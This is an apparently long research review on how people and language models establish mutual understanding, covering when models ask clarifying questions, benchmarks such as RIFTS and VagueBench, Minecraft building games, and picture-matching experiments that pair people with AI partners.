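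Signs of failure also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns contained a repair or another sign of failure, and when the first turn did, the next one did too 30% of the time. The figures for Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, and an uncorrected misunderstanding could well cause another, as Clark and Schaefer argued about Ann and Bob. But hard requests would produce the same pattern even if one failure didn't cause the next, because someone who wants a difficult program will probably need to correct both the first attempt and the second. A better test would compare, on similar tasks, second turns that followed a sign of failure with second turns that didn't.

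### Three times less likely than whom?

The study's best-known finding is that language models were "three times less likely to initiate clarification" than humans. The humans were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, compared with 2% for the models. But users and assistants have different roles, and a user who receives 600 words of advice has much more to ask about than an assistant that receives a one-line request.

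On this evidence, the models asked what users meant about as often as people in the assistant's role, who also clarified in 2% of turns.

Even that comparison is rough. Booking a hotel involves a few details that both people know about in advance, so requests are seldom ambiguous in the way that "clean up my desktop" is. When a human assistant asks which price range the user wants, the question probably counts as a follow-up rather than a clarification under the study's definitions, because it seeks additional information. The researchers found this boundary difficult to draw, and most of their early disagreements were about it. Their check on the automatic labels covered 108 messages, only seven of which were clarifications, so a difference of a few percentage points between two rates is not very reliable.

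These doubts matter less for the gap in repair, which is much larger. Users corrected language models in 18% of their turns and human assistants in 3%. If models and people clarified equally often but users had to correct the models six times as often, the models were asking too few questions for the requests they received, or asking about the wrong things.

Part of this gap must come from the tasks. People can find far more to object to in a story or a program than in a booking, and they often discover what they want only when they see a draft. Politeness may also contribute, since the listeners whom Schegloff and colleagues recorded avoided correcting each other, and users have less reason to be polite to a machine. However, Corti and Gillespie found that people started fewer repairs with a chatbot, which would make the true gap larger.

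The ratio of 15.6 follow-ups to one is harder to interpret. The study's example of a user follow-up is a request to make a story longer, which is more an instruction than an attempt to understand. Human assistants do seem to have taken more of the initiative, but the size of the ratio partly reflects how often people ask a chatbot for changes.

The best evidence that models clarified less than people comes from the earlier experiment, because it compared teachers and GPT-3.5 at the same points in the same lessons. Teachers clarified in 3.8% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. This comparison covers only one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

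### Acknowledging and over-answering instead of asking

The two studies reach seemingly contradictory results on acknowledgements, mostly because they define them differently. The first counted only messages that did nothing else, such as "I see", which chatbots rarely send, and found that GPT-3.5 used far fewer than people. The second also counted openings that repeat the request, such as a sentence promising to write a story just before the story begins, and found that the models used too many.

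Shaikh and colleagues say these openings give a false sense of understanding. Between people, an "uh huh" is evidence of understanding because a listener who was lost would usually have asked. A model that asks for clarification in only 2% of turns says "Certainly!" before good and bad guesses alike, so the user learns almost nothing from it about which to expect. The robot that said "Got it" misled people in the same way. Repeating the request is only slightly more informative, for the reason Traum gave about verbatim display.

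Over-answering, which Shaikh and colleagues found in 45% of the models' turns, is easier to defend. In their example, a user wants a story, and the assistant explains how to plan one and then adds a sample story. They group over-answering with clarification because both reduce the risk of misunderstanding. An assistant that is unsure which of two things a user wants can supply both, and the user can ignore one.

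When answers are quick to produce and short to read, covering several interpretations at once can take less joint effort than asking a question. Someone who asks how to say "you're welcome" in French is better off with a formal and an informal version than with a question about the occasion. The effort grows with the length of the answer and falls entirely on the reader, who may have to search a page of text for the part meant for her. This approach also doesn't work for actions that exclude each other. An assistant asked to clean up a desktop can describe both deleting the files and sorting them into folders, but it can carry out only one.

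### A benchmark of requests that need a question

Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS to compare models on the same requests. They decided which requests call for a clarifying question by looking at what the original users did next. If users typically have to correct or clarify after a certain kind of request, an assistant should presumably have asked first.

They trained a small language model, the forecaster, to predict the user's next move from the request alone, without seeing the assistant's reply. This is a hard problem, and the forecaster was only modestly good at it. Given one request that led to a certain reaction and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. The researchers therefore kept only requests for which its prediction had been right, and from those took the ones it was most confident about. The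 result was 1,740 requests in four groups:

| Predicted next move by the user | Example request | Reply that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or reword | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question |
| Clarify | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question |
| Build on the answer | Advice for a powerlifter a week before a meet | Follow-up question |
| None of these | Convert one data type to another in Rust | No question |

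The models tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They handled 96% of the last group correctly and 2% of the other three, for an overall average of 23%. Since the last group makes up 24% of the test set, a program that never asked anything would have scored about the same. Reasoning did not help much. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 25%. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, asked slightly fewer questions on programming tasks with extended reasoning than without it.

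Adding the forecaster to Llama 3.1 8B raised its score to 54%. Whenever the forecaster predicted trouble, the system added an instruction to ask a question. The model could evidently produce the questions, which suggests that its main difficulty was deciding when to ask them. However, the test requests had been selected using a very similar forecaster, so some of the improvement comes from the two forecasters making similar predictions.

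RIFTS is better evidence that these models rarely asked for clarification than that they should have asked three quarters of the time. A list of common causes, like one on a doctor's website, is a useful reply to the question about tailbone pain. Another request in the benchmark is for a prediction for a football match. The assistants of 2023 could not look up recent results, so users were bound to be dissatisfied, but an assistant that can search the web may be able to answer without clarification.

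The scoring also gives no credit for stating an assumption. An assistant that replied "I'll assume you mean a heart emoji in this photo" would fail, just like one that guessed silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, uses a fairer scheme with separate categories for asking, stating an assumption and showing no awareness of the gap.

### Current models still rarely ask

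Tests on newer models have produced similar rates. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced VagueBench, which they built by removing information from real requests to a commercial assistant. One original request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version keeps the five-bullet format and economic focus but replaces the instruction to summarise with "work on this article". The "fully vague" version also removes the format and focus.

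GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6% of intent-vague requests and 10.8% of fully vague ones. The rates were 8.8% and 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.4% and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two human annotators thought 96% to 100% of the same requests warranted a question.

The annotators saw the complete request beside the vague one when they judged whether the missing part mattered, so gaps were more obvious to them than to the models. Many of the intent-vague requests were also easy to guess, since a user who wants five bullet points about an article is almost certainly asking for a summary. The fully vague requests are a better test, because "Help me work on this article" could mean editing it, translating it or finding its sources. The strongest of these models still went ahead with about nine in ten of these requests without asking for clarification.

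*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested even newer models as agents that operate a computer for a user. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in under 5%. Models may be starting to ask more often, but the tasks differ too much from VagueBench's to establish a trend.

The models' questions were often poor. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements. Some of the repetition was reasonable. When the user had asked to review an action before the agent took it, agents asked questions in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, which necessarily means repeating what the user has said.

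### Training models to ask selectively

Telling a model to ask more still produces unnecessary questions, as Shaikh and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a prompt that encouraged questions, it asked them on 38% of intent-vague requests and 43% of complete ones. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that turned users' questions into database queries got better results when instructed to ask more. Most of the agents' questions concerned real ambiguities when the limit was two, but only about half did when the limit was ten. The rest covered unimportant points or things the user couldn't answer.

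Several groups have tried to train models directly on when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, worked mainly with questions about financial tables, such as one asking for an amount when the table lists it for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards both the decision to ask and the content of the clarifying question. The model gets a bonus for asking when the user's question is ambiguous, and loses the same amount for asking when it is clear or failing to ask when it is ambiguous. To score the content, a separate copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the clarifying question gets a larger reward if the reply raises that probability.

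Zhang and colleagues reward each question for the missing details it obtains. Their method, DialogGRPO, first maps out many possible conversations about a request. At each point in a conversation, another model proposes several questions, and a simulated user who knows the full request answers them. A question scores well if it recovers details immediately or leads to a point from which the rest can be recovered. The model then learns to favour questions that score higher than the alternatives at the same point. Questions therefore get credit for later benefits, which ordinary preference data leave out.

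*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping game in which a customer asks about "that jacket". The assistant can ask about an attribute, such as the brand or the position on the rack, or name the item it thinks the customer means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points, which is the expected-cost rule with a very small penalty for asking.

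| Model | Asked when the request was unclear | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping game: Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26% | 52% |
| Shopping game: trained to imitate ideal play | 100% | 0% |
| Financial tables: Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 33% | 41% |
| Financial tables: trained with CIGAsk | 87% | 26% |
| VagueBench: Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 2% | 2% |
| VagueBench: prompted | 38–47% | 43% |
| VagueBench: trained with DialogGRPO | 88–91% | 5% |

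The untrained model in the shopping game asked questions twice as often when it had no need to as when it did. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the basket or help with something else, and it would have earned more points by never asking. Questions at the end of a chatbot's reply are often offers like these, so counting question marks would badly overstate how often chatbots check their understanding.

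Training clearly worked better than prompting in all three settings, but each result is more limited than it looks. The perfect score in the shopping game depends on giving the assistant a list of candidate items. The list has one item if the request is clear and several if it is ambiguous, so the assistant only has to notice whether there is more than one. A request like "clean up my desktop" doesn't come with a list of possible meanings. Deciding when to stop asking questions was the harder problem in the game. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method uses a small added component to choose between a prepared question and a prepared answer. On requests that needed three questions, it stopped at the right point 83% of the time, compared with 67% for imitation.

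Only about 16% of the questions in the financial tables dataset are ambiguous, and the trained model asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones. At the rates in the table, roughly three out of five of its clarifying questions would go to people who had been clear, because clear questions are so common.

DialogGRPO has the best balance, but some of its benefit may not come from asking. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the final answers covered what the user wanted, from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.49 to 0.64 for intent-vague requests and from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests. The model hardly ever asked about complete requests, so training must have also improved the answers in some other way. The gain for fully vague requests was nearly twice as large, from 0.38 to 0.67, and questions probably account for much of the difference. The habit of asking transferred only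 partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained model asked for clarification on about 16%, up from 1%.

The simulated users in these studies know what they want and answer exactly what the assistant asks. People don't always do so, as in Clark's example of the tea order. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users and then tested it with 76 real people.

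The training data consisted of detailed descriptions of photographs with some of the details hidden. The model earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered by asking questions. In the experiment, participants looked at a picture, described it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. An image generator then tried to reproduce the picture. Each person did three rounds with the trained model and three with the original.

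With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the original model, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images moved closer to the target by 0.016 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.009 for the original model. That improvement is small in absolute terms, and nobody asked whether participants could see it. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total despite answering fewer questions.

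In this experiment, both versions had to ask another question after every answer until the participant chose to stop or they reached the limit of 15 questions. In tests with simulated users where the trained model could choose when to stop, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer of the hidden details.

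## Building games in which people left ambiguity unresolved

When a request is unclear, people who build things together often pick a likely interpretation, act on it and leave it to their partner to object if they are wrong. Benchmarks such as RIFTS and VagueBench are instead based on the assumption that a good partner asks a question.

Much of the evidence comes from a game set in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. For *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019) recruited 40 volunteers to play in pairs, communicating only by typing. One player, the architect, sees a target structure and tells the other, the builder, how to copy it. The architect can watch from any angle but can't touch the blocks. The builder, who can't see the target, can place and remove blocks of six colours.

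The researchers recorded 509 games. On average, the architect sent 22.5 messages per game, while the builder sent 8.2 and placed or removed a block 49.5 times. Architects relied heavily on what the builder had just done, with instructions such as "one up" or "two more in the same direction".

### Which ambiguities prompted a question

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) tested whether ambiguous phrases led people to ask for clarification. It combined two existing sets of labels for 100 of the games. One set marks what each utterance does, including clarification questions ("what color blocks?") and confirmation questions ("like that?").

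The other set comes from *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025). Two professional linguists looked at pictures in which each block had its own label, and recorded which blocks or which earlier part of the conversation each phrase referred to. A phrase counted as ambiguous in the comparison if it had two or more possible referents.

The 100 games contained 182 clarification questions, 218 confirmation questions and 40 ambiguous phrases. Only one of the 40 was close to something a player later asked to clarify.

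Most of these ambiguities were harmless. When an architect typed "that's perfect", nobody needed to know exactly which blocks "that" covered. Others were in the builder's questions, such as "like this?", and the architect could correct whatever was wrong.

One match in 40 is also about what chance would produce. The games contain 3,343 utterances, so if the 182 clarification questions had been about randomly chosen utterances, about two of them would have concerned the ambiguous phrases. The result is no evidence that ambiguity prompts questions, but it doesn't show that people avoid asking about it.

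The labelling may also hide some of the link. When the players understood a phrase differently, the linguists recorded only what the speaker meant. In one game, the architect used "the green block" for a whole pillar of green blocks, and the confused builder asked about it. Under this rule, such a phrase could count as unambiguous even though it had prompted a question. The linguists also agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.43 on five games), although many of their disagreements were about slightly different sets of blocks.

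People sometimes asked what a phrase referred to. When an architect told a builder to walk to the right side of a triangle, the builder asked "my right?", and the architect changed the instruction to "your left". But people probably ignored most of the ambiguities a careful reader could find, usually because resolving them didn't matter for the task.

Builders' questions were mostly about the task. They asked for a colour, position or orientation that the architect had left out. They also tried to anticipate the instructions, as when one asked, "are we going to repeat what we did on the other side?"

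Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, classified all 4,904 builder messages in the full collection. Builders asked about an instruction in 914 of them and about the task as a whole, such as what came next, in 252. In another 1,021 they asked whether something already built was right. Nearly half of their questions therefore came after they had acted.

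### What the models asked

Madge and colleagues gave language models the conversation up to each marked point and had them write the next reply. A model playing the builder had to list the blocks it would add or remove, and could also ask a question. The table shows how many questions each model asked in total, and how many of those were about one of the 16 ambiguous phrases referring to objects in the game.

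| | Questions in total | Questions about the 16 ambiguous phrases |
|---|---|---|
| People | not counted | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

When an architect asked for a tower "on top of the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end that was, whereas the human builder had started building without asking.

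Models playing the builder were told that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, while the human players were told only to communicate naturally and avoid idle chat. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how their natural habits differ. Assuming each model replied once at each of the 440 marked points, it asked a question in 63% to 87% of its replies. But Madge and colleagues chose 400 of those points because people had asked something there, and they didn't test any clear instructions. The models might have asked just as often when nothing was unclear, as Qwen nearly did on VagueBench when its prompt encouraged questions.

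Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more questions, and more relevant ones. They count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table whose developer trained it to reason at length before answering. Llama 3.3 asked the most questions, but it is also by far the largest model. The cleanest comparison is between Llama 2 with and without the instruction to think step by step, and the difference there is small. The worked example had a larger effect, but it ends by asking which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so it showed the model the kind of question the researchers were counting.

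Some of the models' questions would also have been hard to answer. One model asked whether "the same thing on the other side" meant mirroring the blocks "with respect to the y-z plane at x=0". The players' building area had no markings for compass directions, so a human architect would have struggled to identify that plane.

No model built something and then asked "like that?" The models wrote only one reply at each point and were not shown the results of their moves, so the test gave them little reason to ask.

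### Acting first and checking afterwards

In one complete game published by Narayan-Chen and colleagues, the architect asks for a V shape with a purple block as its point, but doesn't say which way the V should face. The builder makes one out of floating blocks and types "yeha?" The architect replies, "Like that, except perpendicular to the edge". The builder turns the V around and asks "there?", and the architect says "Yup".

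The builder could have asked about the direction first, but only if they had noticed that it was missing. The architect may not have noticed either until the builder made a V facing the wrong way. Acting in view of a partner can therefore expose a misunderstanding that neither person suspects, like the one between Ann and Bob over "She's leaving".

The same builder sometimes asked before building. Before putting up a pillar of seven blocks, the builder asked "what color?", since a two-word question could avoid having to replace all seven. When a later instruction made no sense, the builder typed "literally what".

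The builder lost little by building the V without first asking for clarification, because the finished shape showed how the builder had understood the request. The blocks were easy to remove, and the architect was watching and had no other job.

In Clark and Krych's Lego experiment, pairs took an average of 90 seconds per model when the director could see the builder's workspace and 194 seconds when it was hidden. In a sample of one model per pair, checking that a block was in the right place took 5% of the time with a visible workspace and 21% with a hidden one. Builders often held a block just above where they thought it belonged, which let the director object before they attached it.

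Mistakes were rare in both conditions, with five faulty models out of 140 when the workspace was visible and seven when it was hidden. Pairs with a hidden workspace achieved nearly the same accuracy by talking more. Builders who worked alone from taped instructions got 39% of the models wrong, even though they could replay the tape as often as they liked.

Acting on an ambiguous instruction before clarifying it can waste work, even when a partner is watching. In one Minecraft game, the builder misunderstood "the previous one", placed blocks in the wrong position and had to move them. In another, the builder acted on "the same thing on the other side" and then had to make extensive changes. At both points, a model generated a question about the ambiguous phrase, but nobody tested whether an answer would have prevented the extra work.

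### Questions and mistakes in a puzzle task

In *Predictions of Miscommunication In Verbal Communication During Collaborative Joint Action*, Paxton, Roche and colleagues found that questions were associated more with failure than with success, which suggests that they aren't a reliable sign of good grounding. Twenty pairs of students took part, with each partner building their own copy of a three-dimensional grasshopper or lizard from about 27 pieces. Each partner held about half of the instruction cards. They could talk freely but couldn't see each other or each other's pieces.

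A research assistant watched the videos and judged whether the two partners' pieces matched at the end of each of about 8,500 turns. The pieces matched after about 65% of them. Mismatches were more likely after turns that answered a question (p < 0.001) and after turns with spatial words such as "up" or "left" (p = 0.004). They were less likely after turns containing a word of agreement such as "yeah" (p < 0.001).

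Paxton and colleagues summarise this by saying that more successful pairs used less ambiguous language and fewer questions. But every pair eventually finished the puzzle, and the analysis compares turns rather than pairs. It also doesn't test questions directly, only the turns that followed them.

Questions may be linked to mismatches simply because people ask when something has already gone wrong, not because questions do harm. Suppose one partner's piece is upside down and she asks which way the holes should face. The other says "up", and the assistant judges the match at that moment, perhaps before she has had time to turn the piece over. A useful question would then count as a failure. A better test would compare how long mismatches lasted with and without a question.

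The result for spatial words has a similar weakness. Paxton and colleagues treated all spatial words as ambiguous because the partners had no shared view, but people also need these words to give new instructions, and the pieces may not match until the partner has carried those instructions out.

### Why counting questions is misleading

The number of questions a builder asks is a poor measure of grounding, because the same number can have different causes. A builder who asks nothing may have had clear instructions, may be checking each step by placing blocks where the architect can see them, or may be lost and guessing. Frequent questions may come from a careful builder or from one whose partner explains things badly.

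Some test designs also leave no room for checking afterwards. Shi and colleagues trained a model to choose between building, asking for clarification and everything else. They classed questions such as "Is this the cross you wanted?" as everything else, along with greetings. In *CRAFT* (2026), a building game for language models, the builder can either move one block or request clarification each turn, so it can't place a block and ask about it in the same turn.

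Newer work tries to measure whether a question was worth asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs scenarios that call for a question with similar ones in which the agent should act, so an agent that always asks gets no advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the exchange shifts the model's beliefs towards what the user wants. For building games, it would also help to record how soon a partner could see a wrong guess and how much work it took to correct it.

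By that standard, the V was very different from a silent guess, because the architect could see the builder's interpretation within seconds and was invited to correct it, even though the builder never stated it. An assistant does much the same when it sorts a few files while the user watches, then asks "like this?"

This stops working when the result doesn't show how the builder interpreted the instruction. Narayan-Chen and colleagues show a game in which the builder has placed one red block and could still reach the target by continuing in any of three directions. An architect looking at that block can't tell which direction the builder has in mind. The builder has to place enough blocks to make the interpretation clear, but not so many that a mistake takes long to undo. Narayan-Chen and colleagues report that builders sometimes misplaced a whole series of blocks before the architect stepped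 in.

It also fails when partners can't see the mistake or don't mention it. Two of Paxton's pairs thought they had finished when something was still wrong, such as a grasshopper with upside-down legs, and learned of it only from the experimenter. People sometimes let an error pass even when they notice it, as Clark did with his tea.

Waiting for a partner's mistakes before adding detail also doesn't suit actions that are hard to reverse. In the puzzle task, a mistake only meant that the students went home a little later. Paxton and colleagues say the strategy is untenable in medicine, where a mistake could kill someone.

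Watching takes effort too, and the architects had agreed to do it. People often hand a job to an assistant so they can do something else. Even a user who watches may not keep up, since software can move hundreds of files in the time a builder takes to place one block.

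## The matching task repeated with a language model as partner

In the Minecraft tests, language models wrote single replies that no architect answered. Matching pictures over several rounds is a harder test, because a pair that agrees on a good name early can use it later. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had used with tangrams, with an AI as one or both partners. LVLMs, or large vision language models, take in pictures as well as text.

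The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a fixed order. The matcher had the same pictures mixed with several others and had to put the right ones in that order. Few of the baskets had an obvious name. Partners could type to each other as much as they liked. They kept their roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and saw their score after every round.

The study covers 89 pairs: 32 of two people, 18 of two AIs, 17 with an AI director and a human matcher, and 22 with a human director and an AI matcher. The AI was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none" so that it would reply quickly. Participants knew that their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which.

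### Only the human pairs improved

The table shows how much each measure changed per round on average. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

| | Accuracy (percentage points) | Words in the whole conversation | Turns | Words describing the baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | +4.0 | −74.9 | −4.1 | −36.6 |
| Two AIs | −5.3 | (+10.6) | (−0.3) | (−1.8) |
| AI director, human matcher | −15.3 | (−24.7) | (+0.2) | −37.3 |
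| Human director, AI matcher | (−1.1) | (−129.1) | −5.7 | −32.0 |

Human pairs became more accurate while doing less work. They were typing too, so typing alone can't explain why the other pairs didn't improve.

Pairs of AIs started well, with about 11 of the 12 baskets right, but ended with about nine. They wrote nearly the same amount each time:

| Two AIs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
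|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Words | 1,355 | 1,403 | 1,422 | 1,384 |
| Turns | 29.5 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 28.4 |

Pairs with an AI director and a human matcher began at 85% accuracy. If their accuracy fell by 15.3 points in each of the next three rounds, it would end at about 40%. These pairs used roughly as many turns as human pairs but twice as many words. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher had the lowest accuracy in the first round and used the most words and turns in every round.

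When an AI directed a person, its descriptions shortened about as fast as those in human pairs, but accuracy fell sharply. Shorter descriptions alone are therefore not evidence of agreement. The AI directors also reused less of their earlier wording as the rounds went on, so the matcher kept having to interpret new descriptions of baskets she had already identified.

### How the AI failed in each role

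One AI director had to describe a bucket-shaped basket that closely resembled another. In the first round, the human matcher pointed out that two baskets fitted the description, and the AI told her to choose the darker one with the narrower band. In the second round, it gave almost the same description, and she asked four questions about the band and the body before placing the basket correctly.

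In the third round, the AI described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, so she placed the wrong one. In the fourth, it described a shallow open basket, and she objected, "that was already placed". The AI replied that in that case the basket was correct for this position too. Two people who had struggled with the same pair of baskets could later refer to one as "the one we worked hard on last time".

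The errors in the last two rounds came from the AI director describing the wrong picture, perhaps because it had lost its place in the grid. Agreeing on a name would not have fixed this, so some of the steep fall in accuracy may reflect poor tracking of pictures. But the AI's reply to "that was already placed" was a failure of grounding, because the matcher had given it clear evidence of a mistake and it didn't check.

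Most human matchers gave their AI directors little help of this kind. Zeng and colleagues report that matchers often just typed "got it", and that the few who asked questions at first soon stopped. Participants in mixed pairs generally recognised that their partner was an AI, rating it about 13 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 77 for human partners. Corti and Gillespie found that people start fewer repairs with a chatbot, so the decline may be partly due to people no longer trying.

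An AI matcher failed differently in a conversation about a rabbit-shaped basket. The human director described it as looking into the camera, and the AI asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the second round she mentioned its red eyes, and the AI asked about the feet again. She then adopted the AI's wording and added the feet to her description. By the fourth round she had shortened it to "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the AI kept restoring details that neither of them needed, confirming it as the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet".

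AI matchers usually accepted a description by repeating all of it, whereas people typed "done" or "ok". The AI matchers sometimes repeated a description and then placed the wrong basket. This supports Traum's doubt that verbatim repetition is the best evidence of understanding.

The prompts probably caused some of this behaviour. They required the AI matcher to draft a question with every reply, even when it saw only one possible basket, and they told the AI director to encourage confirmation. The needless checks are therefore weak evidence about what the model would do without such instructions.

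The line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", which was in the prompts for both AI roles in every round, may have mattered more. The director's prompt also said, correctly, that the baskets were in a different order, but a model that took the first statement literally would have had no reason to reuse a name.

### What reasoning changed

Zeng and colleagues also tried several variations with pairs of AIs, but ran each only once or twice. A single basket is worth 8.3 percentage points, so small differences between these runs mean little.

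With a simpler prompt, accuracy still fell, from 100% to 75%. This prompt left out the communication rules and the instruction to reason before replying, but it probably kept the statement about different baskets.

Turning reasoning on had a clearer effect. Pairs with low, medium and high reasoning scored 92%, 92% and 100% in the last round, compared with 77% in the main experiment. The large decline disappeared, which suggests that switching reasoning off had caused much of it. Accuracy did not rise steadily in these runs, so Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground, but pairs that start with 11 or 12 baskets right have almost no room to improve.

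With reasoning set to high, the director's descriptions also shrank from 663 words to 327, although the whole conversation shortened only from 1,981 words to 1,809. This resembles the human pattern more closely than any result in the main experiment, but it would need many more runs to be convincing.

Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever model directed, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 8% and 63%. One of the Claude pairings used 1,690 words in the first round and got only a quarter of the baskets right. That pair may have had more trouble recognising the pictures than agreeing on what to call them.

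In a larger study, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, using high reasoning throughout, with recordings of 42 human pairs. One partner described a coloured tangram on a board of 20 and the other identified it. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in nearly all. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents used about 90% as many.

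To test whether partners had agreed on their wording, the researchers created artificial pairs by matching a description of a figure from one pair's conversation with a description of the same figure, from about the same stage, in another pair's. Partners with a conceptual pact should share more wording with each other than with strangers. Among humans, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the agents, 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs.

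This is good evidence that overlap in wording between two copies of a model doesn't show that they have agreed on anything, but weaker evidence that they agreed on nothing. The agents' turns averaged 59 words, compared with seven for people, so almost any two turns would share an expression. A measure of how much wording the agents shared did show a modest difference between real and artificial pairs.

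The agents also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. Each game ended as soon as the director gave away the target's label, so a figure came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 in the human games. This rule may also explain why failures were concentrated in late rounds, a pattern Wang, Mishra and colleagues connect with the demands of a longer history. There were 45 unsuccessful rounds in 45 games, which is what the rule would produce if every game ended with the director giving away a label.

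*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025) also warns that task success doesn't show that partners have grounded what they said. If the director writes 59 words each time, the pair may succeed without reaching any agreement, but the matcher has to read all 59 words each time.

### Partners of the same kind

Pairs of AIs can improve at the matching task in some conditions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangrams and had partners swap roles after every turn. Each tangram came up once in each of five blocks. The matcher couldn't reply and could only choose a tangram, and both partners then saw whether the choice was right. The AI was GPT-5 with low reasoning.

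| | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and an AI | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

The AI pairs' improvement looks like the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found, but the studies differed in several ways. Jones's partners learned the result of each choice immediately, so a director could repeat a description that had just worked. Jones's model could also reason a little, and Zeng's low-reasoning pair held steady. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

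The mixed pairs did badly in both studies. People mostly compared the figures with familiar things, as in "the ice skater", while the AIs tended to list shapes and angles. AI directors were more likely to repeat a description that had worked than one that had failed, but only when their matcher was another AI rather than a person.

Jones and colleagues then told the AI to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. In this second experiment, 59% of its partners thought it was a person. The human-AI pairs wrote about as briefly as human pairs. They were slightly more accurate than pairs using the original prompt, but still much less accurate than human pairs. Pairs of AIs with the new prompt were both brief and accurate, so the model could evidently use short names with a partner like itself.

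Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can agree on names. That fits the results, but their game also kept partners from discussing how they saw the figures. In the original tangram task, a matcher who couldn't see the skater could say so and suggest something else. Here a person could only choose a figure and see that the choice was wrong. The experiment shows that mixed pairs adapt poorly to feedback, but it doesn't test whether they could agree on names by talking.

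Better instructions can help pairs of AIs in other puzzles. In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), two copies of GPT-4o succeeded in 60.5% of conversations across four tasks, but in only 34% of those on a tangram task. They often complied too readily or repeated a strategy that had failed. Instructions aimed at these faults raised average success to 70.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and it was not paired with people.

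### Models as overhearers

A model might do better if it only had to follow two people who were good at the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, using transcripts of ten human pairs matching pictures of baskets and dogs. The human matchers had made no errors. Seven models read the conversations and tried to choose the same ten pictures from 13.

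The large commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged between 46% and 76% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures. They didn't improve consistently as they read more of the same pair's conversations. Schober and Clark's human overhearers rose from about 80% to about 90% over four rounds, and those who started listening late scored 68% to 73%. The comparison is rough because the people saw different pictures, but they also had to keep up with a recording, while the models could consult the whole transcript.

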